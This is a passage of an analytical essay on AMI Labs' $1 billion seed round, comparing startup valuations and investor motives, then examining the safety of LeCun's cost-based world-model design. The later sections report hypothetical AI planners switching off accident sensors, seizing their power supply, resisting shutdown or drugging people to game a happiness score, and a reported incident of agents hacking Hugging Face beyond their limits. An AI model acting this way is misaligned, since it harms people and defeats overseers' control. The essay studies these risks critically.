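| Original owners | – | 1,000,000 | 65.5% | $3.34 billion |
| First tranche | $11 million | 200,000 | 13.1% | $0.67 billion |
| Second tranche | $1,089 million | about 326,000 | 21.4% | $1.09 billion |

Ineffable's price per share rose about 61-fold in a month. Across the two tranches, investors bought 34.5% of the company for $1.1 billion. At that average price, Ineffable was worth about $3.2 billion after the round, or $2.1 billion before it. On this measure, it was much cheaper than AMI.

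Whether the average price is the right measure depends on who bought the cheaper shares. If the same firms bought both tranches in the same proportions, they effectively paid the average price, and the $5.1 billion valuation was mostly for show. A startup might like that arrangement because a high valuation impresses recruits and later investors. But if early backers bought the first tranche and different investors bought the second, the later investors paid the full price and joined a company with even more dilution already built in. The early backers would then have made a very large profit for taking the risk a month earlier.

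AMI might also have sold a first tranche of shares at a lower price. If so, its outside investors would hold more than 22.7% and would have paid less on average than the headline valuation suggests. The French Tech Journal reported that the fundraising closed in two and a half weeks, which makes two sales a month apart unlikely but does not rule out a sale before the fundraising began.

Ineffable took the record for Europe's largest seed round from AMI within about two months. The division of Ineffable's round into tranches hardly affects the record, because the second tranche alone was larger than AMI's $1.03 billion. AMI would still hold the record only if the initial $11 million counted as Ineffable's whole seed round and the rest as a separate, later round.

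A rise in valuation can also overstate earlier investors' gains. Stanciuc reports that Flapping Airplanes' valuation quadrupled between January and October 2026, which puts the January figure at about $1.5 billion. The company raised $180 million in January. If both valuations were post-money, that bought 12% of the company, and the October round diluted the stake to 10%, or $600 million of the $6 billion valuation. On paper, the January investors' stake was then worth 3.3 times what they had paid. The valuation rose by more than that because it included the cash raised in October.

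Another complication is that startup investors usually buy preferred shares, which commonly entitle them to get their money back before founders and employees receive anything. Suppose AMI's new shares carry this right and someone later buys the company for $1.5 billion. The seed investors could take back their $1.03 billion instead of the roughly $340 million that their 22.7% stake would otherwise bring. This protection would make their shares worth more than the founders' shares, but the valuation applies the same price to both. The protection is one reason an investor might accept a high valuation without believing the company is worth that much.

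### AMD's purchase of World Labs

Private funding rounds price a small part of a company, but in September 2026 the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy all of World Labs, the best-known startup working on world models besides AMI, for $8.2 billion. The purchase closed on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026). Fei-Fei Li became AMD's chief scientist, and her researchers will continue to develop their own models and also work with AMD's engineers.

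AMD's purchase of World Labs is evidence against the view that investors were foolish to pay billions for this kind of research. Investors had valued World Labs at about $5 billion in February. If that was the post-money valuation, their shares gained 64% in seven months, and if it was pre-money, they gained 37%, before allowing for any new shares issued in between. AMD also paid more than twice AMI's pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion. World Labs had raised about $1.2 billion by then, but even if it had spent none of that, AMD would have paid $7 billion for the rest of the company, which is still double AMI's valuation.

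However, World Labs was further along. It was two years old and had about 70 employees, including a team that builds software for training robots in virtual worlds, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia rival AMD to buy industry pioneer’s AI start-up World Labs* (2026). AMD therefore paid about $117 million per employee, much less than AMI's investors did. World Labs had also released Marble, which generates three-dimensional scenes. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised AMD on its investment in the February round, calls Marble the company's first product, whereas Etzioni describes it as a limited research release. Outsiders could try it either way, and AMI had nothing similar in March.

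AMD was also paying for things that AMI's financial investors could not use. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said that she wanted World Labs' researchers and that understanding the models would help AMD build better systems. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* that the two companies had already been working to run World Labs' models efficiently on AMD's chips. If the researchers help AMD take even a little business from Nvidia, the deal could pay for itself even if Marble never earns much. AMI may find such a buyer too, since Nvidia and Samsung are already shareholders, but the price would depend on what AMI was worth to that company.

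That working relationship makes AMD's judgment better informed but less independent. AMD says in *Investing in World Labs* that it had bought shares in two earlier rounds. It knew World Labs far better than an outside bidder would, and had seen its technology running on AMD hardware. But Li called Su a great friend and an early investor.

AMD paid entirely in its own shares, which had nearly tripled in price in 2026 because investors expected the company to profit from spending on AI. At their price at the start of the year, the same shares would have been worth only about $3 billion. A sceptic could say that AMD exchanged one asset inflated by the AI boom for another, but this objection is strong only for someone who already thinks AMD is overvalued. The shares had real value to AMD's owners, who gave up about 0.8% of a company worth roughly $1 trillion, and AMD could have sold them to the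 public for cash instead. AMD's share price barely moved after the announcement, although the purchase was too small relative to the company for that to mean much.

Even if AMI could repeat the sale, its seed round would not be a great success. If a buyer paid $8.2 billion for AMI and the company had issued no more shares, the seed investors would get back $1.86 billion. That is 1.8 times their money, or about 13% a year over five years, well short of the threefold return that venture funds hope for. Li also told Bloomberg that World Labs needed more computing power as its ambitions grew. World Labs had raised slightly more than AMI, so AMI's billion dollars may not last as long as it sounds.

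### What happened to the other labs

When investors pay mainly for a team, they risk its members leaving, as several did at Thinking Machines. Its $2 billion round was the largest seed round on record when it closed in July 2025, and it attracted investors in large part because Murati had recruited so many former OpenAI researchers. That October, the company released Tinker, a tool for adapting existing AI models, and co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta. In January 2026, co-founders Luke Metz and Barret Zoph, who had been chief technology officer, returned to OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence also lost one of its three founders, Daniel Gross, to Meta in 2025.

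An investor can't stop researchers from leaving, and the companies best able to hire them are often direct competitors. Three co-founders left Thinking Machines within seven months, yet FutureSearch's *What will AMI Labs' most recently reported post-money valuation be*, a forecast from an AI forecasting service, says that the company has been in talks at $40 billion or more, over three times its 2025 valuation. So far, this counts against Etzioni's view that investors are buying CVs, since the departures should then have made the company worth much less. The evidence is weak, because the talks may fail and nobody has paid that price. Still, investors willing to discuss that figure must have thought that the company was more than its original list of founders, or that Murati and the researchers who stayed were the important ones.

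AMI is more exposed to the loss of one person. LeCun proposed the design AMI exists to develop, and many people have heard of the company because of him. His departure would raise doubts about the research and the company's ability to recruit.

The valuations of other labs without a product also rose quickly. Safe Superintelligence went from $5 billion to $32 billion in well under a year. Reflection AI, which Etzioni listed at $8 billion in May 2026, had reached $25 billion pre-money by the time of FutureSearch's forecast. AMI has announced no new round since March, and FutureSearch still gives its latest valuation as about $4.53 billion post-money. Its value may have changed since then, but AMI had plenty of cash and little reason to sell shares, so nobody had to set a new price.

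FutureSearch's median forecast for AMI's latest reported valuation at the end of 2027 is $6 billion, with a one-in-ten chance of $25 billion or more. Its lower estimates are all close to the present $4.53 billion, largely because AMI may not raise money before then. If AMI sold no shares, its reported valuation would not change even if its research went badly, so the forecast is better read as a prediction of the next funding announcement than as an estimate of what AMI is worth.

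### Is a fair price among peers a fair price?

Whether AMI's funding looks extravagant or normal depends on which companies count as peers. The largest seed round of 2015 was $50 million, and the largest to close in the first months of 2025 was $200 million, according to PitchBook figures in Garfinkle (2025), *Mira Murati’s reported $2 billion ‘seed’ funding*. AMI raised about twenty times the first amount and five times the second, but its funding looks normal next to Ineffable's. The comparison with Ineffable is better for judging whether LeCun got special treatment, because labs like it were competing with AMI for the same investors and researchers at about the same time. The earlier rounds show how unusual this whole group of labs is, although Garfinkle points out that seed rounds were growing long before the AI boom.

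The prices in the group are also not independent. Nvidia has invested in all six labs in the table. Investors pricing a new lab look at what others paid for the last one, so a single generous deal can raise the price of those that follow. If $4 billion really was a going rate, the five labs priced at about that level may reflect one judgment that other investors copied, rather than five separate judgments of what a new lab is worth.

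A table like this also probably makes the group look more successful than it is. It leaves out any lab that asked for $4 billion and found no investors, since companies rarely announce a failed fundraising. Price increases are reported quickly, but a lab whose prospects have worsened will usually put off selling shares for as long as it can. Its old valuation stays in lists such as Etzioni's, and the fall may not appear until the lab runs out of money.

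Better evidence would have to come from people with less reason to look at the last funding round, such as customers who pay for a lab's technology or a company that buys a lab outright. AMD's purchase is the closest example so far, and it suggests that at least one world-model company was worth more to a buyer than its investors had paid. But it is only one case, and AMD paid with shares whose price also depended on enthusiasm for AI.

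AMI's $3.5 billion valuation was not expensive for a new lab with a famous founder in a year when investors were eager to fund such labs. The going rate was $4 billion, so an investor who had already decided to buy into one got a fairly good price. But if a lab of this kind is really worth half the going rate, or $2 billion, AMI's investors still overpaid by 75%.

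## Why did researchers and investors welcome the round?

Most people who welcomed AMI's round gave reasons that had little to do with its price. Researchers were glad that someone was funding a different kind of AI research, while investors praised the team and the uses they expected for its work. Few of these supporters were neutral, since many had worked with the founders or stood to gain from AMI's success. They may still be right, because people who know a research group well are often its best judges.

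### Paying for a different idea

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning professor at New York University, where LeCun also teaches, welcomed money for ambitious work at a time when the big labs were taking similar, cautious steps. Neil Zeghidour praised large rounds for science-driven startups. He co-founded one, the Paris voice-AI company Gradium, and such companies can raise money more easily once investors are used to paying for research.

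Wilson's argument doesn't require LeCun to be right about LLMs. Suppose LLMs have an 80% chance of leading to human-level AI. Adding another LLM lab that would fail for the same reasons as the existing ones barely raises that chance. Adding a lab with a different method that has a 10% chance of succeeding if LLMs fail raises the total to 82%. Those two percentage points could be worth a great deal to the world, but AMI's investors would get only the part of that value that AMI turned into profit. The argument is therefore a better reason to want the research done than to buy AMI's shares at a $3.5 billion valuation.

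### The team

AMI's senior researchers have expertise suited to the system it wants to build. Saining Xie, the chief science officer, specialises in visual representation learning, which turns images into useful summaries, as the encoder in a JEPA does. Michael Rabbat, the vice president of world models, works on predicting what happens next. Pascale Fung, the chief research and innovation officer, is known for work on human-centred AI. Patience (2026), in *Yann LeCun’s AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round*, called this concentration of expertise "genuinely unusual" for such a young and small company. Nick Patience is an analyst at Futurum, a research and advisory firm that has worked with technology companies he discusses, though he holds no shares in them.

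For some investors the team mattered more than the technology. *Investing in AMI* (Settle and Deveney, 2026) explains why the writers' firm, Greycroft, co-led the round. They argue for world models because data from the physical world is continuous and noisy in a way that language is not, but they write that their conviction comes from the team. They were also impressed by LeBrun, who had founded three companies and had a clear plan for turning research into working systems. This is close to Etzioni's complaint that investors are "pricing CVs", but Greycroft presents it as a strength.

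Alexander Joël-Carbonell, a partner at HV Capital, which also co-led the round, says in the firm's *World Models* that AMI's researchers had excellent pay at OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook, and that "they're not doing this for the money". If experts give up good salaries to join a project, that is better evidence than an investor's praise, because they understand the work and bear a real cost. But that cost may be smaller than it looks, since an employee who owned 0.2% of AMI after the round would have about $9 million of stock at the seed price, although it would be hard to sell.

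### The promise to publish

AMI promised to publish its research and release some of its code. For outside researchers, this was one of the best things about the round, because they could check AMI's results and build on them. The promise probably also helps AMI recruit scientists who want to keep publishing.

AMI's investors have more mixed interests, because open publication could make JEPA more popular but also lets larger companies copy what works. Patience advised watching whether AMI's early papers supported the claims made for world models.

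AMI's openness has limits. Nabla, LeBrun's medical software company, will get first access to AMI's models under an exclusive partnership. AMI has also said very little about what it plans to sell. According to Begeek's *World models* (2026), Rabbat told a conference in September that the company would talk about its plans when it was ready, and later wrote that it was not discussing a product or a timetable. The head of Physicl, which supplies data to world-model developers, said he could make more useful data if he knew what they were working on. Begeek thinks the silence is deliberate, because revealing a promising market could lead OpenAI or Anthropic to enter it. AMI can still keep its promise to publish papers without disclosing its business plans.

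### Uses where mistakes are expensive

In a WIRED interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion To Build AI*, LeCun said AMI could, for example, build a realistic model of an aircraft engine and help its manufacturer make it more efficient or reliable. He named Toyota and Samsung, both investors in AMI, as early partners. Joël-Carbonell's examples are robots, which do well at fixed factory tasks but struggle in unfamiliar surroundings, and self-driving cars that have to cope with another country's roads.

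In all of these cases, a mistake can be expensive or dangerous. A doctor can correct an error in a draft letter, but a system that acts on its own may take several more actions before anyone notices that the first was wrong. If each action has a 99% chance of being right and nothing corrects the errors, a sequence of 20 actions has about an 82% chance of containing no mistakes (0.99 to the power of 20).

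Health care is the use AMI has described in the most detail. Nabla (2025) announced its partnership with AMI in December, before AMI had raised its money. Nabla wants to move on from transcription to systems that act for clinicians. It says LLMs are poorly suited to this because they invent facts, can reason inconsistently and have trouble with continuous signals such as a patient's heart rate. A world model could instead simulate the effects of a treatment before anyone tried it. Nabla hopes such systems could win certification from the Food and Drug Administration, the American medical regulator.

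When the round closed, Nabla's leaders also argued that LLMs are hard to adapt to small medical fields because they need enormous datasets (Groll, Raison and Lebrun, 2026, *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models*). They point out that American medicine has more than 40 core specialties and over 130 subspecialties, and they think a world model could learn from less data. But they plan to combine world models with LLMs, which they credit with "remarkable capabilities". Their position is more modest than that of LeCun, who told WIRED that the idea of extending LLMs to human-level intelligence was "complete nonsense".

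Nabla's case is weakest where it moves from the faults of LLMs to the virtues of world models. Nabla says that world models would make decisions "deterministic", so the same input would always lead to the same output. But a deterministic system can still be wrong, and it will repeat the error whenever it gets the same input. Engineers can also make an LLM much more consistent by having it always choose the most probable next word. It also isn't obvious that an inspector could audit a JEPA's predictions more easily than an LLM's, since a JEPA's predictions are lists of numbers. And errors can build up when a world model predicts many steps ahead, just as they do in a chain of actions. Patience accepts the criticism of LLMs but doubts that world models remove the problem, and suggests they may offer "a different set of tradeoffs", with their own difficulties in new environments.

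The partnership is also poor evidence of outside demand. LeBrun became AMI's chief executive while remaining Nabla's chairman and chief AI scientist, and LeCun was one of Nabla's first investors. Neither of Nabla's announcements mentions a payment to AMI. Axios (2026) described the deal as Nabla's hedge against Abridge, a better-funded competitor. An order from a hospital supplier with no ties to AMI would be much stronger evidence.

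### The investors' own case

Cathay Innovation invested largely because it trusted LeBrun. Its chief executive, Denis Barrier, said the firm had backed LeBrun at Nabla from the early days and seen his ability to build a company, which AMI combined with "unmatched scientific vision". Cathay led an earlier investment in Nabla, according to Verdict, and ZEBOX Ventures, another AMI backer, took part. Cathay and HV Capital own shares in both companies, so they gain twice if AMI's models improve Nabla's products. This could make AMI worth more to them than to other investors.

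Hiro Capital's interests were harder to separate from its personal ties to AMI's leaders. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who became a partner at the firm in December 2025, said it was the right time to back the science and the researchers behind world models. He had been a senior executive at Meta while LeCun worked there, and Hiro Capital (2026) quotes him as saying he had known and admired LeCun for years. According to the same announcement, LeCun and Laurent Solly, AMI's chief operating officer, both sit on Hiro's advisory board.

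When LeCun joined that board, he in turn called Hiro "exceptionally well placed" to profit from the next phase of AI, according to Tech.eu's *Hiro Capital snaps up Nick Clegg and Yann LeCun, as launches fund* (2025). Luke Alvarez, who runs Hiro, later said the relationship had given the firm an "early heads up" that LeCun was leaving Meta to start a company. Alvarez credited Clegg, an old friend of LeCun's, with bringing LeCun to Hiro.

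Alvarez's interview, Tech.eu's *Hiro Capital boss on LeCun, Clegg, and AI investing* (2026), also gives the size of Hiro's investment, about €50 million. Hiro was named as a co-lead even though this was only 5.6% of the round and bought about 1.3% of AMI. It was still a serious commitment, because €50 million is the most Hiro's new fund plans to put into one company. It was also the fund's first investment, and Hiro was still asking other institutions to invest in the fund. A stake in such a widely discussed European startup would help it raise that money, whatever AMI turned out to be worth. Alvarez said that LeCun's name already attracted AI entrepreneurs to the firm.

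Alvarez said Hiro would probably not back another company developing world models and was more interested in businesses that use them. A fund has good reason not to finance its own portfolio company's competitors, but this also means Hiro's enthusiasm was for AMI in particular, not for every lab with a similar plan.

Some backers wanted AMI's help as well as a financial return. The Korean venture firm SBVA (2026) invested €30 million and hopes to arrange trials of AMI's technology at large Korean and other Asian companies. Part of that money came from a new fund whose investors include the online retailer Coupang and the industrial group Doosan. If AMI helped those companies run their factories or warehouses better, they could benefit even if AMI's shares did poorly. C4 Ventures invested for more conventional reasons. Its partner Valère Rames said AMI combined scientific leadership and a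 new design with a credible plan to use it, although AMI had yet to show that the plan would work.

### Does high demand show that the price was right?

LeBrun, like LeCun, said AMI had been able to choose its investors. Hiro called the round "heavily oversubscribed", which means investors offered more money than AMI wanted to take. They had an interest in saying so, but the claim is believable because the round grew well beyond its December target.

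High demand shows that enough investors liked the price, but not that the typical investor did. If AMI was really worth $2 billion before the round, and 1,000 investors made estimates spread evenly between zero and $4 billion, their average estimate would be exactly right. But 125 of them would value AMI at $3.5 billion or more, nearly twice the 67 investors listed in company filings. AMI could turn dozens of them away and still sell its shares for 75% too much. Investors who thought the price absurd would have no effect on it, because they have no practical way to bet against a private company's shares.

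Investors also watch each other. *世界是个什么模型？* ("What kind of model is the world?"), a journalist's account of the Chinese market (张, 2026), describes an investor who liked a Peking University professor's project but turned it down because its low price suggested that the leading funds were not behind it. When investors think like this, a high price can increase demand.

Patience saw AMI's backers as a "carefully constructed syndicate, not a momentum-driven pile-on". The mix of chipmakers, carmakers and state investors does look deliberate. But AMI could have chosen carefully among investors who were following a trend, and it seems unlikely that all of its backers studied JEPA closely in two and a half weeks. Patience himself thought they were paying mainly for scientific credibility and option value.

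### Why didn't LeCun do this at Meta?

People with no stake in the round were more divided. They argued about it on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers and startup founders. Most commenters there are anonymous, so their posts are a sample of informed opinion, not evidence about AMI's technology.

Several commenters asked why LeCun should succeed now when he had far greater resources at Meta and, in their view, achieved little with them. One defender answered that foundational work takes decades. Researchers trained early neural networks to read handwriting in 1989, but the method didn't become dominant in image recognition until a much larger network of the same general kind succeeded in 2012, and ChatGPT didn't appear until 2022. On this view, LLM companies are profiting from research done long ago, and somebody has to do the research that later companies will build on. Another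 commenter hoped LeCun would bring back the culture of Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T, where scientists invented the transistor and LeCun once worked.

The question about Meta is fair but a little too harsh. Only about three of LeCun's twelve years there came after he proposed JEPA, when the company was turning towards LLMs, and his budget was only part of Meta's resources. Still, three years at a company that rich is longer than many startups get, and AMI's supporters need to explain what will be different. Their best answer is that all of AMI works on LeCun's idea.

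The argument for patience supports the science better than the investment. If world models take as long as neural networks did between 1989 and 2012, JEPA's breakthrough will come in about 2045. AMI's money might last three to five years, and venture funds commonly run for about ten. Bell Labs could wait because AT&T's telephone monopoly paid for it. AMI has no such parent, and Patience notes that labs that raised comparable sums have generally needed a rich patron, as DeepMind had in Google, or a clear route to revenue.

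Another commenter pointed out that researchers had produced most of the field's landmark papers on budgets that were tiny by today's standards, and wondered why a good idea would need so much more. A founder of a three-person startup said the company had already trained a JEPA on health data. Small experiments like that can test parts of LeCun's idea cheaply. The strongest reason for giving AMI a billion dollars is to find out whether the idea works at the scale of the largest LLMs, which small experiments can't show.

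### Did every company become a world-model company?

LeBrun predicted in March that every company would call itself a world-model company within six months, by about 10 September 2026. He had an interest in saying this, because it encouraged investors to see AMI as the original and later companies as imitators.

The prediction was wrong if taken literally, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not relabel themselves and had little reason to. But it was nearly true in robotics, video generation and simulation, especially in China.

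By June, LeCun was complaining that "world model" was "quickly becoming a buzzword", in Associated Press' *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026). Fei-Fei Li called it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI". She divided the systems given that name into renderers, which make convincing images, simulators, which reproduce the physical structure of a scene, and planners, which work out what a robot or other agent should do. AMI wants to build planners. LeCun's own definition requires a system to predict the consequences of its actions, which would exclude many video generators, but their makers are free to use a looser one. In July, 钛媒体's *人人都在喊的世界模型，正在成为AI最大的“概念筐”*, an article on a Chinese technology site, reported that video-generation teams were applying the term loosely to their newest models.

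The most detailed check comes from 张 in August, a month before the deadline. About 100 Chinese companies said they were working on world models, and almost every company making AI for robots had adopted the term. A partner at a leading venture firm thought no more than three to five startups were really developing them. The partner counted only companies that pretrained their own models, which means training them from scratch on a huge amount of data and costs about 100 million yuan ($14 million) each time. This test is strict, since a company could do useful work by adapting someone else's model, and most of the investors 张 quotes are anonymous. But the examples are strong evidence that companies were using the term loosely. A company in Suzhou that began in 2024 by turning users' photographs into 3D models was describing itself as a world-model startup by June 2026. A financial adviser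 told the founder of an ordinary AI app to work the idea into the company's pitch, perhaps by claiming that its user data could predict something.

Investors' behaviour had changed too. Osawa reports in *China's New AI Gold Rush* that investors showed no interest when Hongyuan Lu, a Chinese researcher, tried to raise money for a world-model startup after finishing a doctorate, but were contacting Lu a year later. Palazzolo and Hornstein also found more founders in the United States trying to benefit from the new interest, in *Startup Founded by Ex-Nvidia Researcher Among New World Models Endeavors*.

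Some of this was more than relabelling. *ChatGPT and Claude?* (Olson, 2026) notes that Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent each released a world model within two weeks in April. Some of the shift had also begun before LeBrun spoke. The Deep View lists gaming companies that had moved into the field, including Pokémon Go maker Niantic, which spun out a lab in 2025 to model physical spaces.

AMI helped make the prediction come true. 张 says AMI's round and World Labs' $1 billion round established world models as a category for investors, who then feared missing out. As a result, AMI had more competitors for researchers and money, and the term "world model" did less to distinguish it from them. By the second half of the year, some Chinese startups had begun to replace "world model" with a fresher term, "physical AI".

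## Why was Shelly Palmer both excited and afraid?

Shelly Palmer, a professor of advanced media at Syracuse University and a technology consultant, worried about what would happen if AMI's technology worked. In his March 2026 post "Yann LeCun's $1 Billion Bet Against ChatGPT", he described world models as a probable future for AI and said he loved the journey, but wrote that "the tech also terrifies me".

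Palmer kept asking himself which scared him more, "a future where AI fundamentally misunderstands how the world works" or one where it understands the world completely. *The AI Startup That Raised $1B While Betting Against Generative AI*, a short article on author Rohit Bhargava's website, quotes the passage and also raises the question of how a world model might be corrupted.

Palmer did not say that AMI's valuation was too high, and his fears don't imply that it was. An AI that misunderstood the world would be hard to sell to a carmaker or a hospital, but one that understood it completely would probably be worth far more than $4.53 billion.

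### A wrong prediction or a wrong goal

A system that misunderstands the world can do harm even if engineers give it a sensible goal. Suppose a warehouse robot scores each route as its travel time in seconds plus 1,000 times the chance of hitting a worker, then picks the route with the lowest score. It can take a longer, empty route or a shortcut across a busy aisle.

| | Seconds | Chance of hitting a worker | Total cost |
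|---|---|---|---|
| Long way | 12 | 0% | 12 |
| Shortcut, as the world model predicts it | 4 | 0.5% | 9 |
| Shortcut, in reality | 4 | 2% | 24 |

The robot takes the shortcut because its world model estimates the risk at a quarter of its real value. Raising the penalty to 10,000 would solve the problem here, since the shortcut's estimated cost would then be 54. But no penalty would help if the world model missed the worker and predicted no risk.

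*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes a small-scale case of a planner going wrong in this way on Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position. The planner used LeWM, a world model that predicts embeddings, and scored each plan by the squared distance between the predicted final embedding and the goal's embedding. Some plans scored well even though a separate estimate of the block's final state did not match the goal. The researchers added this mismatch, multiplied by ten, to the squared distance, which steered the planner away from the misleading plans. The fix depends on the two estimates not being wrong in the same way.

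An AI that understood the world completely would not have this problem, but it could still pursue the wrong goal. Suppose factory managers ask an AI planner to reduce accidents, and its plans are scored by how many accidents the sensors record. It could reach zero by reorganising the work or by switching off the sensors. A planner with a poor model of the factory might never find the second plan, but one with a better model would find it and also predict that the managers would switch the sensors back on if they noticed.

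Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, has a similar but much larger worry. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning that AI may work out subgoals that lead it to "want to get rid of people", even if nobody intends harm. He said that today's systems mainly pursue whatever goal people give them, not human well-being.

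### How AMI hopes to keep its systems safe

AMI Labs says on its website that its systems will be "controllable and safe" and will plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". The fullest public account of how that might work is *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), which predates the company. It proposes that the planner score each state the world model predicts by how undesirable it is, then choose the sequence of actions with the lowest total. AMI may have changed the details since.

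The cost of a predicted state *s* has two parts:

C(s) = [u₁ × IC₁(s) + u₂ × IC₂(s) + …] + critic(s)

Each IC is an intrinsic cost that engineers build in, and each *u* is its weight. LeCun's examples for a robot include costs for excessive force, low battery and human pain. The critic is a trained network, with its own adjustable weights, that estimates costs further into the future. LeCun wrote that the intrinsic costs must never change through learning, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

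This has an advantage over training an LLM on examples of requests to refuse. The planner evaluates a plan by its predicted results, so in principle it would reject a harmful plan however cleverly someone worded the request. Engineers would also have a specific place to put a safety rule.

But the paper leaves several ways around such a rule. The system adds the costs together, so breaking a safety limit only raises the total, and a large enough reduction in other costs can outweigh it, as in the warehouse. AMI's phrase "subject to" may mean stricter limits that rule a plan out, though these would still depend on accurate predictions. The intrinsic costs are fixed, but a part of the system called the configurator sets their weights for each task, and it could give a safety cost very little weight. LeCun called the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal.

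Because planning is slow, LeCun also included a faster mode in which a trained network reacts directly to what the system observes, without using the world model or the cost. This network learns by imitating the planner's earlier choices. If it met a situation unlike any in its training, nothing in that mode would check its action before the robot moved.

### Who writes the cost?

The main objection to LeCun's design is that nobody knows how to write a cost function that captures what people want. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued this in detail in May 2023 in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He accepted that the design might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone solved this problem first.

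Byrnes began with the costs that LeCun had suggested. If a low battery counts as a cost and the system predicts that people might not recharge it, plans that give it control of its own power supply will score better. Byrnes argued that pain and curiosity would cause similar trouble, and that removing them would not be enough. Even a system with a useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell, can't finish the job if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that.

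LeCun also suggested costs that would encourage kindness, such as a low cost when people nearby are happy. He did not explain how to build such costs, so Byrnes had to guess. In his version, people rate video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is feeling joy or pain, and a network learns to predict their ratings. An AI could then get excellent scores by strapping people into beds and keeping them on morphine and heroin, if they became delirious enough to thank it. Byrnes did not predict this exact outcome, but used it to show that a system could produce the signs of happiness the network had learned to recognise without doing people any good.

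Searching for the best plan makes such errors more dangerous. Suppose the network badly overrates one plan in a million. A plan picked at random would almost never be one of these, but a planner that compared ten million plans would almost certainly find at least one and would tend to choose it because of its high score.

One reader replied that LeCun's cost module would use the world model's embeddings instead of raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the ratings more reliable, but asked how a fixed cost module could use embeddings that kept changing as the world model learned. For example, if the 40th number in an embedding indicated a person in pain when engineers built the module, and further training moved that information elsewhere, the module would use the wrong number.

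Another reader suggested making the world model learn very slowly so that people and safety checks could keep up, perhaps with its more abstract parts changing little over any five-year period. That might be safer, but AMI's money may last only three to five years. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes from the same month, also proposes changes to the design and argues that the design is worth studying even for people who do not expect it to work.

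Byrnes gives a convincing reason not to take AMI's safety claim on trust, but his criticism matters more for some of AMI's plans than for others. A system that adjusts the settings of an aircraft engine has few actions available, and engineers can agree on what a safe temperature is. For a customer like that, a wrong prediction is a more likely danger than a badly written cost function. Writing the cost function gets harder as AMI approaches LeCun's larger goal of "fairly universal" systems, which could take many more kinds of action in situations their designers never considered. LeCun wants robots to do things they have not trained for, which is where Byrnes expects a learned cost function to be least reliable.

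LeCun does not seem to have answered Byrnes directly. His general answer, which Fortune (2023) reported a month after Byrnes's post, was that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, and engineers later made it very reliable. The comparison is less persuasive now that LeCun has a billion dollars to build the technology than it was when he was describing a distant possibility. It is also easier to agree on whether a jet engine has failed than on whether a general-purpose AI has done what people wanted.

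### LeCun's "zero concerns"

LeCun did not share Palmer's fears. In an interview published on 1 October 2026, he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The headline applies "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the article the phrase refers to recent incidents in which AI agents acted outside their intended limits. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

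LeCun called these incidents "totally preventable" and blamed poor human oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test AI. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. That may be a fair criticism of OpenAI's engineers, but it isn't very reassuring about AI, because Byrnes and Hinton worry about systems that cause harm while doing what someone asked.

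It also fits poorly with LeCun's confidence in 2023 that people were "not stupid enough" to give great power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes, which Fortune (2023) reported from a Meta event. Three years later he was describing leading labs whose sandboxes leaked. Better engineering might have prevented the July incident, but LeCun's earlier argument depended on companies doing that engineering.

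On 12 October, in Seoul, LeCun said that an AI takeover was science fiction and that today's AI was not clever enough to control humanity, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). He added that AI progresses gradually, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. Gradual progress would give researchers time to find and correct mistakes. But the limits of today's AI offer little reassurance about AMI's own technology, because AMI aims to overcome them.

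LeCun also thinks the warnings themselves do harm. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called talk of extinction "extremely destructive" and said it had made some high school students depressed. At the VivaTech conference in Paris, he compared people who would block AI as too dangerous with those who had resisted the printing press, and said that email had brought spam and scams, which people had then fixed (reported in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*). Frightening teenagers with exaggerated claims is harmful, but that has no bearing on whether the claims are true. And people could fix spam after it appeared because email did nothing to stop them, whereas Byrnes is concerned about systems that would have a reason to resist being fixed.

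AMI presents safety as one of its advantages. In 2023, LeCun said that people who called LLMs unsafe were right, but that LLMs were "not the future", according to Futurism. In Seoul, he said that developers could fine-tune LLMs, meaning train them further, so that they did not give dangerous answers. The better this works, the less reason a customer has to choose AMI for safety alone.

### Would AMI's fate settle the argument?

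Palmer ended his post by saying that AMI's fate will show whether the whole industry took the wrong direction. This gives one company too much weight. AMI could fail even if LeCun is right about LLMs, because it could run out of money, lose him or choose the wrong first customers. A competitor's world model could also succeed even if JEPA fails.

*AMI's Research-First Slows Data*, a market research note from Sacra, describes another way AMI could lose. Its competitor Skild already sells software for robots, and each robot Skild's customers use brings in revenue and new training data. AMI is spending its early years on research, so even if it understands the problem better, it may have less data than Skild when it starts selling.

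AMI's failure would therefore be weak evidence against LeCun. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that he is right about LLMs being unable to reach human-level intelligence. Suppose also that AMI has a 20% chance of success if he is right, and a 5% chance if he is wrong, because it might still find useful work in factories. Then:

- If AMI succeeds, the chance that LeCun is right rises from 50% to 80% (0.10 ÷ 0.125).
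- If AMI fails, it falls only to about 46% (0.40 ÷ 0.875).

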